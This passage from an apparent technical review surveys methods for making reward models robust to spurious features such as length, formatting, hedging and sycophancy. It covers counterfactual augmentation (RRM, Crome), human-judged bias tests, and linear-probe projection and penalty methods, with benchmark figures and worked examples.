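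The advantage did not carry over to every task. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) studied natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Edited examples improved generalization there, but no more than a similar number of ordinary examples did.

### Edits that miss a causal feature

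*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) proves that, for a linear model, training on edited examples removes all weight from the spurious features if the edits change every causal feature and nothing else. The editors don't need to know which features are spurious. But if the edits change only some of the causal features, the model treats the rest as spurious too.

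A reward head with weights for accuracy, clarity and length shows how this happens. In the original pairs, the better answer is ahead by 1 on all three features, so training from zero toward a lead of 2 gives each a weight of 2/3. Adding edited pairs that differ only in accuracy, with the same target lead, forces the accuracy weight to 2 and the other two weights to sum to zero. Training from zero keeps those two weights equal, because no pair distinguishes clarity from length, so both end at zero. When two answers differ only by 1 in clarity, the original head gives the clearer one a 0.66 probability of being preferred, while the new head gives it 0.5.

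In Joshi and He's standardized setting, training on partial edits does worse than no augmentation if the edited features account for less than about 77 percent of the causal features' squared strength. They also tested real edits, using 1,400 inference examples in each training set. A model trained on edits that inserted words was 79.3 percent accurate on new edits of that type, compared with 74.9 percent for a model trained on ordinary examples. On edits that added or removed a negation, it was 55.0 percent accurate, compared with 69.3 percent. On a question-answering task, however, training on single-word replacements also improved accuracy on several other kinds of edit.

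The edits can themselves introduce shortcuts. Joshi and He found that the crowd workers' inference examples strengthened two known biases, reliance on negation words and reliance on words that both sentences share. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses a language model to write the edits instead. The method first searches the training data for the word pairs that best predict a label, then creates examples in which each pair appears with a different label.

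### RRM: responses to other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) creates new comparisons for reward models without editing any text. It separates two influences on an annotator's choice: how well a response serves its prompt, and "artifacts" that depend only on the responses, such as length or bold text. For each prompt, the method draws two other examples at random, which gives six responses, two written for the prompt and four for other prompts. It labels a response written for the prompt as better than one that wasn't, and labels two responses written for other prompts as tied.

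Each original pair yields eight new wins and six ties. In the eight wins, the originally preferred and originally rejected responses each make up half of the winners and half of the losers, so winners and losers have the same average length. In Liu and colleagues' original data, the preferred response was longer in about 60 percent of pairs, while their augmented data were much more balanced.

Most of the new comparisons are very easy, so Liu and colleagues scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and discarded those it already predicted to within 0.2 of the correct probability. This left 2.4 million training examples, including the original 700,000.

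RRM raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. Almost all of the gain came from difficult conversations, where accuracy rose from 51.5 to 65.6 percent, and safety, where it rose from 78.5 to 83.9 percent. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent. In another test, each reward model scored 64 responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring response was kept. With RRM, the average length of the chosen responses fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters, and their length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5 to 62.8 percent.

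The ties contributed little. When Liu and colleagues trained a language model against a version of RRM without ties, its length-corrected win rate was 51.7 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for the full method.

The rule of ranking on-topic responses above off-topic ones makes sense only if even the rejected responses are acceptable. That is doubtful for dangerous requests, where the rejected response may be a set of harmful instructions. The rule would rank those instructions above a harmless answer to another question.

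### How Crome builds its training pairs

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds edits aimed at quality. It uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write new responses based on about 60,000 preference pairs in UltraFeedback.

1. Gemini reads a question and its two answers and names five attributes that should determine quality. For a request for a table of two causes of global warming, it named accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. It then lists specific things that would raise or lower each one.
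2. For each attribute, Gemini writes a worse version of the preferred answer and a better version of the rejected one, with instructions to leave the other attributes alone. A further prompt checks each rewrite. The pair of original and rewrite gets an ordinary preference label.
3. Crome takes two answers to the same question, original or rewritten, and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the label is a tie.
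4. A reward model trained on the original data scores all the new pairs. Crome keeps a pair only if the predicted probability is more than 0.2 away from the label, which counts as 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie.

The last step keeps a tie only if the original reward model gives one of the two useless answers a probability above 0.7. Such a strong preference is a sign of a shortcut, since neither answer addresses the question. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

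With Δ as the first answer's reward minus the second's, the loss is

L = −Σ log σ(Δ) − λ · Σ ½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

The first sum covers the original preference pairs and those from step 2, with the preferred answer first in each pair. The second sum covers the ties. λ is 1 in the experiments. A tie contributes 0.69 to the loss when the two scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training pulls the scores together.

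### Crome's results

The paper's headline gains over RRM on RewardBench are up to 5.4 points overall, 13.2 in safety and 7.2 in reasoning. The table gives averages over three training runs with Gemma 2 9B, which are slightly lower. The pairwise models read both answers together and predict the winner, while the Bradley-Terry models score each answer separately.

| Reward model | RewardBench (%) | Difficult conversations (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) | reWordBench (%) |
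|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, standard | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 60.0 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Pairwise, Crome | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 72.7 |
| Bradley-Terry, standard | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 61.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, RRM | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 65.7 |
| Bradley-Terry, Crome | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 69.8 |

The headline figures come from the pairwise models. In the Bradley-Terry design, which is closer to the reward models discussed here, Crome leads RRM by 2 points overall but does worse on difficult conversations. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, all six models scored between 74.0 and 75.2 percent, with Crome slightly behind in both designs, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

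Crome's gain on reWordBench, which applies edits that shouldn't change the ranking, comes partly from higher general accuracy. By the paper's measure, accuracy fell by 19.8 percent between RewardBench and reWordBench for pairwise Crome and by 21.5 percent for pairwise RRM, so Crome is only slightly less sensitive to the edits.

In best-of-N tests, GPT-4 compared the responses that Crome and RRM picked. With 4 candidates per prompt, it favored Crome's pick 28 percent of the time and RRM's 14 percent, and the rest were ties. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45 and 22 percent. The ratio is about the same, so the wider margin mostly reflects fewer ties.

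A safety test measured how often the chosen response complied with a harmful request. With 2 candidates to choose from, the rate was about 32 percent for all three models. With 32 candidates, it rose to 39.4 percent with Crome, 41.7 percent with RRM and 42.1 percent with the standard model.

When Gemma 3 27B, an open model, wrote the rewrites instead of Gemini, the pairwise lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. The paper takes the remaining lead as a sign that the method's strength doesn't come only from the language model's knowledge. But the smaller lead suggests that much of the original gain depended on the quality of Gemini's rewrites.

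### Can the spurious features stay unnamed?

Crome's central claim is that nobody has to specify which features are spurious. CausalRM also tries to avoid this, working inside the embedding, but it uses only annotators' choices, while Crome uses a list of causal attributes. Joshi and He's theorem partly supports Crome's approach, because it shows that complete edits to causal features are enough to expose the spurious ones. Crome proves a similar result, with an error that grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features.

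Crome's theorem assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. Length breaks this assumption because a more complete answer is usually longer. Crome's tied pairs are meant to fix this. A short answer that loses to a longer one under their own question ties with it under an unrelated question, so length alone should not earn a reward.

This works for features that an answer keeps under any question, such as length, headings, stock phrases and a confident tone, but not for features that exist only in relation to the prompt. Suppose a user writes that modern art is lazy and one answer agrees. If we attach that answer to a question about taxes, it no longer agrees with anything the user has said, so a tie there provides no evidence about sycophancy. The same is true of answers that restate details from the prompt.

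Even for length, the ties leave a loophole. Consider a reward of the form

r = relevance × (quality + length)

On an unrelated question, relevance is zero and every pair ties, as required, but length still counts as much as quality when the question is relevant. A linear head could not represent the product if the embedding represented length the same way for every prompt, but a large network easily can. The paper's own explanation, that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only if the answer's content is relevant, allows for this.

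The experiments also included ties that would close this loophole. Gemini rewrote the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping its own style, and the pair was labeled a tie under the original question. This version did best on reWordBench, where both answers are normally relevant, while the unrelated-question version did best on RewardBench. The rewrites did not always match the content exactly, so some of these ties were mislabeled.

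*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the influence of spurious attributes and Crome as strengthening the influence of causal ones. In practice Crome needs both, since every version trained with ties was more robust than one trained only on the improved and degraded answers.

A more basic problem arises if Gemini shares the reward model's bias. Crome doesn't need a list of spurious features, but it does need Gemini to list the causal ones, and training will reinforce any feature that Gemini wrongly includes. In the global warming example, one of the degraded answers had lost its table, so the reward model learned to prefer the version with a table, which was correct because the user had asked for one. If Gemini also listed format for questions where it doesn't matter, the new pairs would differ only in format, and one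 answer would still be labeled as better. In the two-weight example, with format in place of length, training on such pairs would give format a weight of 2 and quality a weight of 0.

The prompts may make this mistake more likely. When Gemini lists what raises or lowers an attribute, its prompt includes both answers and marks the one annotators accepted, so a trait that merely accompanied the accepted answer could end up on the list. In the later check, a language model judges whether the rewrite changed the intended attribute, but not whether that attribute belonged on the list.

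### Named biases and human judgments

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) started instead from five named features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they used RATE's double rewriting to make 100 pairs of answers that differ mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote served as the standard. The researchers then scored the pairs with four open reward models, all trained on the same preference data.

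The human votes change which preferences count as biases. The reward models favored the list in 89.5 percent of the formatting pairs, but people favored it about as often. The models favored the longer answer 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent. A test without human judgments would have ranked list formatting as the worst bias and might have missed jargon. Over all five features, the models disagreed with the majority vote on 39.4 percent of pairs. Some of this disagreement is noise, since the annotators often split, especially on length.

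To find a possible source, they examined 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one answer used a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent, a weak association compared with the models' excess preference for it.

They then looked for training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes with a few hundred ordinary examples, produced these changes.

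| Feature | Preference for answers with the feature (points) | Disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the average gap between how often models and people preferred the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores hardly changed. But agreement clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon, and the annotators for vagueness were three of the researchers.

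Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for lists and sycophancy to overcorrection, because the models had not favored these features more than people did. The two-weight example shows how this can happen. In the new pairs, the preferred answer is ahead by 1 in quality and behind by 1 on the added feature. Starting from weights of (1, 1), training toward a lead of 2 on these pairs gives (2, 0), which is ideal. Training toward a lead of 4 gives (3, −1), which penalizes the feature. The rejected answer has more of the feature in every new pair, so these pairs don't stop the feature's weight from falling below zero, but ties like Crome's would.

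### Augmentation as a test of the original model

Augmentation can also show what the original reward model relied on. Suppose the added pairs contain answers that differ only in jargon and are labeled as ties. If training on them sharply lowers the scores of answers full of jargon, the original model probably rewarded jargon. A model that ignored jargon would already have scored the answers in each pair equally, so training on these pairs would have changed nothing.

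When someone has already named a property, scoring the edited pairs with the original model is a simpler test than retraining. Retraining is more useful when nobody has named the property. For example, RRM's rules don't mention length, yet the responses it selected from 64 candidates were 41 percent shorter than those the ordinary reward model selected. This is good evidence that the ordinary model had favored length or something closely tied to it.

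Liu and colleagues also tested this with a known shortcut. They added the opening that Yang and colleagues later used, "Sure, here is the response:", to 10 percent of the preferred training responses. They then added it at random to new candidate responses and had both reward models choose among them. The ordinary model chose responses with the opening more often than RRM did. The researchers knew the shortcut in this test, but in ordinary data a change in scores can have several other causes.

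Training on counterfactual responses may help simply because it adds training data. The added data explained most of the improvement when He and colleagues trained on inserted biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models only with the originals, so they can't rule this out. For image classifiers, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) includes a control in which a "random teacher" accepts or rejects each generated image by chance. If random selection worked as well as careful selection, the benefit would come from augmentation in general.

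Overcorrection is another possible cause. A head with weights (2, 0) doesn't use the added feature, but training it toward a lead of 4 on pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues also gives (3, −1). Its scores for answers with the feature would drop sharply, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the original head had rewarded the feature. Training on ties avoids this error because ties favor neither answer.

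Editing can also introduce a new spurious feature, the editor's style. GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' training pairs, so a model could lower its loss by penalizing GPT-4o's style. GPT-4o rewrote both answers in their test pairs, which gives some protection against rewarding this shortcut in the evaluation. Testing on edits by people or a different language model would be safer.

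Finally, raw scores can change without changing how the model ranks responses. If training doubles a head's weights from (1, 1) to (2, 2), the reward for extra length also doubles, but the rankings don't change. Comparing rankings, or dividing the scores by their overall spread, removes this effect.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses unlabeled edited responses to detect reliance on spurious features during training. Simple rules remove formatting, padding or stock phrases from the preferred response, and the current model scores both versions. If the edit greatly changes the preferred response's lead over the rejected one, or flips their ranking, that pair gets less weight in the Bradley-Terry loss, down to a minimum of one tenth. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark with misleading style differences, this raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3 to 50.0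 percent.

When the researchers measured sensitivity only once, before training, accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5 percent, below the ordinary model's. They suggest that the model has not yet formed its shortcuts, so the early measurements pick out the wrong pairs. The method also can't supply evidence missing from the data. If every pair in the two-weight example has the same differences in quality and length, they all get the same weight, and the solution is still (1, 1).

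## Linear probes and what removing a direction shows

Researchers use a linear probe to test how an embedding represents a property such as length, which they can't learn by rewriting a response and measuring the change in its reward. The probe is a direction, and its score for a response is the dot product of that direction with the response's embedding. If these scores separate long answers from short ones on new data, the embedding encodes length. Researchers can then remove the direction from the embeddings and measure how the rewards change.

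### Building and checking a probe

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, built probes for five open reward models. To find a direction for length, they paired concise correct solutions to mathematics problems with much wordier correct ones to the same problems. Long and short answers from an ordinary dataset would also differ in topic and quality, and the probe could pick up those differences instead.

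They ran each solution through the reward model and took the embedding of its last token, which is the one the reward head reads. The probe is the difference between the average embeddings of the two groups, scaled to length one:

p = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

Here m₊ is the average for the wordy solutions and m₋ is the average for the concise ones. A common alternative is to fit a logistic classifier to the embeddings and use its weights as the direction. Either way, the test has to use new examples, because when embeddings have several thousand numbers, a linear classifier can perfectly separate a few hundred training examples under almost any labels, including random ones.

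Hewitt and Liang proposed a further check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They train a second probe of the same kind on a control task, where the labels are random and the probe has to learn them itself. The original probe's selectivity is its accuracy minus the control probe's accuracy. If selectivity is low, the original probe may be accurate only because it can learn arbitrary labels. In tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy, which is a reason to keep probes simple.

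A control can also test whether a probe relies on a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will help a model answer directly. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing a state's position in the chain. One control gave all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control. If the long answers in a length probe's training data came mostly from certain topics, a similar control could give each topic a random label.

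### Features that the output ignores

If a probe passes these checks, the embedding encodes the feature, but the head may still give it no weight. Last-layer retraining shows why no probe of the embedding can determine whether the head uses the feature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko et al., 2022) describes the method. It starts with an image classifier that has learned a shortcut, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on a small set of images balanced across groups, for instance with as many waterbirds on land as on water.

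In the two-weight example, retraining the head on balanced data would change its weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0). The embedding stays the same, so a probe for the spurious feature would be exactly as accurate as before, even though the output no longer uses that feature.

Retraining does not always work this well. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that, on medical data, retraining the last layer can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

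Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, removed a shortcut without any balanced labels. The researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used a version of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. All 2,066 training images had landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the labels gave no reason to prefer the bird to the background. The researchers then showed the network 64 other birds on both backgrounds and took the average difference between the embeddings as the background direction v. The simplest of their penalties is

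λ · E[ (∇s · v)² ]

where s is the classifier's output and ∇s is its gradient with respect to the embedding. For a linear head, ∇s is just w, so the penalty is zero exactly when the head gives v no weight.

Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 51.6 percent with ordinary training and between 93 and 97.7 percent with various forms of the penalty. Under three of these forms, the original background probe still worked almost perfectly afterward, but under the forms with the highest accuracy, its performance fell toward chance. When the researchers applied the penalties at a middle layer instead, worst-group accuracy was 85.9 to 93.8 percent, and the probe's AUROC was always at least 0.98. The probe could still detect the background, but the output had largely stopped depending on it. In general, a probe that developers use as a training target becomes less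 reliable as a check on the trained model.

Worst-group accuracy also depended on which direction was penalized. With a frozen encoder, it was about 90 percent for the average difference and about 80 percent for a logistic classifier's direction. The best direction for detecting a feature can differ from the direction in which the feature moves the embedding.

Suppose lengthening an answer adds 1 to the first number in a two-number embedding, while differences in topic add the same random amount to both numbers. The average difference between long and short answers points along (1, 0). A classifier separates long from short answers better with (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the topic and leaves only length. If the reward head's weights are (1, 1), a longer answer scores 1 point higher. But (1, −1) is perpendicular to these weights, so deleting that direction from the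 embeddings changes no scores, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that length has no effect.

### Deleting a direction

Null-space projection removes the part of an embedding h that lies along the probe p:

h′ = h − α (p · h) p

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component, and smaller values remove only part of it. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first mostly reflecting quality and the second mostly reflecting length, and the reward head is w = (1, 0.5). A good, plain answer at (2, 0) scores 2.0. Padding it moves the embedding to (3.8, 2.4), which scores 5.0. Both numbers rise because padded text resembles detailed text, so the length direction is p = (0.6, 0.8).

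The value of p · h is 1.2 for the plain answer and 4.2 for the padded one. Subtracting these multiples of p leaves both answers at (1.28, −0.96) with a score of 0.8, so padding no longer raises the score. But a poor, plain answer at (0, 0) scores 0 before and after, so the good answer's lead over it falls from 2.0 to 0.8. Removing p also removed most of the quality signal, because quality has a component along p.

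Editing the head gives the same scores as editing every embedding:

w′ = w − α (w · p) p

In the example, w · p is 1, so the new head is (0.4, −0.3). Its weight on the second number is now negative, so raising only that number would lower the reward.

With a linear head, the average difference in score between the probe's two groups of examples is w · (m₊ − m₋), where w is the head's weight vector and m₊ and m₋ are the groups' mean embeddings. Full projection always makes this difference zero on the examples that produced the probe, so a zero there is no evidence that the method works. The difference before projection is the average change in reward between matched examples, which an auditor can measure without a probe. Projection is informative when researchers apply it to new examples and check what else changes.

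### Length in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three are from the Skywork V2 series, built on Llama 8B, Qwen 8B and Qwen 0.6B. The others are a Llama 8B model from AllenAI and an older model built on DeBERTa. To test length bias, they used grade-school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a verbose correct one (477 words). The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one, before and after projection.

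| Reward model | Concise correct solution (%) | Verbose correct solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7 percent accuracy came from preferring the longer text. Projection removed that preference. The four newer models had the opposite problem. They were 7.5 to 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was verbose, and projection narrowed these gaps to 3 to 6.4 points.

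Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' dislike of verbosity to training data that developers had curated against length bias. The rewriting may also be partly responsible, because a Llama 8B model wrote the verbose solutions by expanding the concise ones and could have made them worse. All the long examples and none of the short ones were rewrites, so the length probe may also have picked up traces of rewriting. RATE avoids this problem by comparing two rewrites.

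The researchers then applied the probes to RewardBench 2, a benchmark with much more varied prompts. Projection reduced the correlation between DeBERTa's rewards and response length from 0.611 to 0.067, so the direction found in mathematics solutions carried over. For the other models, the correlation was already positive, between 0.27 and 0.47, and projection raised it slightly, most clearly for AllenAI's model, from 0.369 to 0.441. Judged by correlation alone, these models favored length and projection made them worse, whereas the mathematics test had shown them penalizing length. The correlation has the same weakness as the naive comparison described earlier, because longer responses in the benchmark may be better.

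Removing the length direction by projection lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Removing the directions for length, position, uncertainty and stated confidence together also lowered it to 69.3 percent. Fein and colleagues conclude that projection did not significantly degrade accuracy, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points, roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. AllenAI's accuracy fell by 1.9 points. DeBERTa's fell from 26.4 to 24.2 percent, but it hardly distinguished good responses from bad ones even before projection.

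Accuracy can also stay nearly the same despite a loss of signal like the one in the worked example. For one of the Skywork models, removing the uncertainty direction cut the average lead of preferred responses from 20.2 to 5.2 points but barely changed accuracy. Fein and colleagues regard such a drop in the lead as a sign that they had removed spurious correlations. It could also mean that the direction carried part of the quality signal and that enough of the signal remained to preserve most rankings.

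They also had each reward model choose the best of 64 responses, after fitting new probes to similar responses. Projection raised average accuracy on mathematics from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, almost entirely because DeBERTa improved from 32.8 to 36.4. On general instructions, projection improved the length-corrected win rate of the responses chosen by four of the five models, but AllenAI's choices got worse. An existing length correction reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the average correlation was 0.116 in size, slightly above its original 0.10, compared with 0.035 for projection. The pooled figure was misleading because best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt.

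### Uncertainty and position

To test how reward models treat uncertainty, Fein and colleagues compared answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with direct versions of the same answers. A good reward model should prefer the direct version of a correct answer and the hedged version of a wrong one. All five models usually preferred the direct version even when the answer was wrong. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After projection, the effect was much smaller, ranging from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6 across the models.

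Projection also made the preference for direct answers depend on whether the reward model ranked the plain answers correctly. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama had preferred the direct version 99.7 percent of the time when its ranking was correct and 98.6 percent when it was wrong. After projection, these figures fell to 65.4 and 33.7 percent. In 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four datasets, the reward model favored hedging on questions it got wrong. Projection doesn't mathematically guarantee this result, so it is good evidence that the bias had been hiding a useful signal.

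These tests used the same hedging sentence as the probe. To check other wording, the researchers collected 257 cases from RewardBench 2 in which projection changed the preferred response. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses 3.29 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty, compared with 2.40 for the old ones. The direction thus captured hedging beyond that one sentence, although the difference in ratings is small.

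In a related test, where each answer came with a label of low, medium or high confidence, full projection helped one model and harmed another. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation between the preferred confidence level and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama. Removing only half of each component left Skywork-Llama's correlation at 0.35. The preference for confidence was mostly a bias in Skywork-Qwen, but in Skywork-Llama it contained information about which answers were correct.

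Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in a list of options. On multiple-choice mathematics, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points after projection. For Skywork-Qwen 0.6B it fell only from 17.2 to 16.0, and for Skywork-Llama it didn't improve.

The result for Skywork-Qwen 0.6B is surprising because position was easy to erase from its embedding. In a separate check, removing one fitted direction lowered the AUROC for detecting position from 0.89 to 0.51, close to chance. Position had probably already affected how earlier layers evaluated the answers, and removing it from the final embedding would not undo that effect.

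### Agreement with the user

Projection failed most clearly on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options. On questions that the reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, it switched to a wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time when a suggestion was added, depending on the model.

They then built a probe from answers that agreed or disagreed with the user and removed its direction. The last two columns of the table show the effect on BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. A wrong suggestion hurts on questions the reward model would otherwise get right, and a correct one helps on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

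| Reward model | Accepts wrong suggestion, all datasets (%) | Accepts wrong suggestion, BIG-bench (%) | Accepts correct suggestion, BIG-bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 68.7 → 64.6 | 41.2 → 34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 43.1 | 54.5 → 30.2 | 65.9 → 26.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 23.7 | 36.5 → 16.0 | 57.0 → 16.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 58.3 | 55.4 → 52.4 | 78.0 → 19.6 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 30.8 | 30.5 → 17.7 | 35.9 → 16.0 |

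All five models accepted both correct and wrong suggestions less often. But on the mathematics questions, AllenAI's acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 75.6 to 88.7 percent, while its acceptance of correct ones fell from 96.3 to 27.6 percent.

A linear head gives each direction in the embedding a single weight. If agreement moves the embedding the same way whether the user is right or wrong, the head has to reward both kinds of agreement or neither. Consistent with this, classifiers had trouble telling agreement with a correct claim from agreement with a false one, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.77. The reward for agreement should depend on whether the claim is true, and a single direction for agreement can't represent that.

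Fel and colleagues report better results from a penalty during training. They studied the language model OLMo 3 7B. Training it on preference pairs with DPO makes it more sycophantic, even though a language model judged fewer than 1 percent of the examples to be sycophantic. Discarding 30,000 pairs flagged by a sycophancy probe helped only slightly. Penalizing the loss's reliance on a sycophancy direction kept sycophancy near its level before DPO and preserved most of the gains in ability. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. But the researchers measured sycophancy by how often the model changed its answer after a user said the answer was wrong. A model that refused every correction would do well on this measure, so the result doesn't show that the penalty avoids the trade-off in the table.

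Fein and colleagues also describe a bias toward the writing styles of particular language models. For each of 4,800 responses, they measured how much more probability one language model assigned to the text than nine others did, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. These are existing responses, so Qwen-like text may have scored higher because it was better.

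They class style with sycophancy as too complex for a linear fix, but the evidence for style is weaker. They didn't report measuring rewards after removing a style direction. When they removed one fitted direction from the embeddings, the AUROC for detecting style fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, roughly similar to the result for position.

### Penalties and other edits

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, keep the embedding intact and subtract a probe's score from the reward:

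R̂ = R − λS

S is the sycophancy score and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the probe and the reward head used the same embedding, with S = p · h, subtracting λS from the reward would change the head from w to w − λp. Projection is then the special case λ = w · p, which is 1 in the worked example. A larger λ penalizes sycophancy rather than just removing the reward for it. Papadatos and Freedman chose λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original reward.

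Their probe is also meant to separate good agreement from bad. A version trained only on opinion questions gave any agreement a high score, so they added film reviews with known sentiment and labeled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. Two more sets of open-ended questions brought the total to 398 examples. A probe on the model's 16th layer classified 94 percent of the held-out examples correctly.

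To test the penalty, they asked a language model for comments on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. They then used the reward to choose among up to 32 responses. Sycophancy here means more positive comments when the user claims to like the poem. With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, choosing from more responses increased sycophancy under the original reward and reduced it under the penalized one. The experiment didn't measure whether the chosen comments were still accurate or useful.

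A successful penalty doesn't reveal what the original reward model relied on, because a penalty can change behavior that the model never encouraged. With a second reward model, Starling-RM, choosing comments by the original reward already made them less sycophantic, and the penalty reduced sycophancy further.

The same caution applies to *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which edits the reward head using several directions at once. For each of eight reward models, the paper selects the three or four kinds of flawed answer that misled the model most, such as answers with invented authorities or missing caveats. It calculates a direction for each kind using only pairs in which the model had scored the flawed answer higher. After the edit, the models scored the sound answer higher 21.1 percentage points more often on new pairs of the same kinds.

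The researchers used edit strengths α between 1.1 and 2.5, and any value above 1 reverses the head's weight on a direction instead of just removing it. In the worked example, α = 2.5 would change w · p from 1 to −1.5, so padding would lower the score. The edited models may therefore be penalizing these features. The researchers reported an average gain of 2.4 points on RM-Bench, but they had considered RM-Bench scores when choosing α.

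They also tried removing a general style direction, estimated by comparing the longest and shortest quarters of a set of sound answers. This changed accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of −0.8 points, ranging from −15.4 to +8.6 across individual models. A direction based on ordinary long and short answers apparently did a poor job of capturing what had misled these models.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to detect attributes such as length and confidence, then edits the reward model's head along the direction in which the embeddings vary with each attribute. Editing for one attribute raised accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points, averaged over five reward models. Editing along the autoencoder's own output directions gained only about half a point on each benchmark, so the gain depended heavily on how the researchers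 estimated the direction, as it did with Waterbirds. Editing for several attributes at once did slightly better than editing for one, though Lamparth and colleagues warn that optimization can shift to the biases that remain.

CIRM, the method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edits individual neurons. Across 500 examples, the researchers correlated each neuron's activity with length, three style features such as bold text, and the share of words repeated from the prompt. They fixed the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations at their median values whenever the model scored a response. This affected 1.7 percent of the neurons in GRM, a two-billion-parameter reward model, and less than 0.1 percent in the larger FsfairX.

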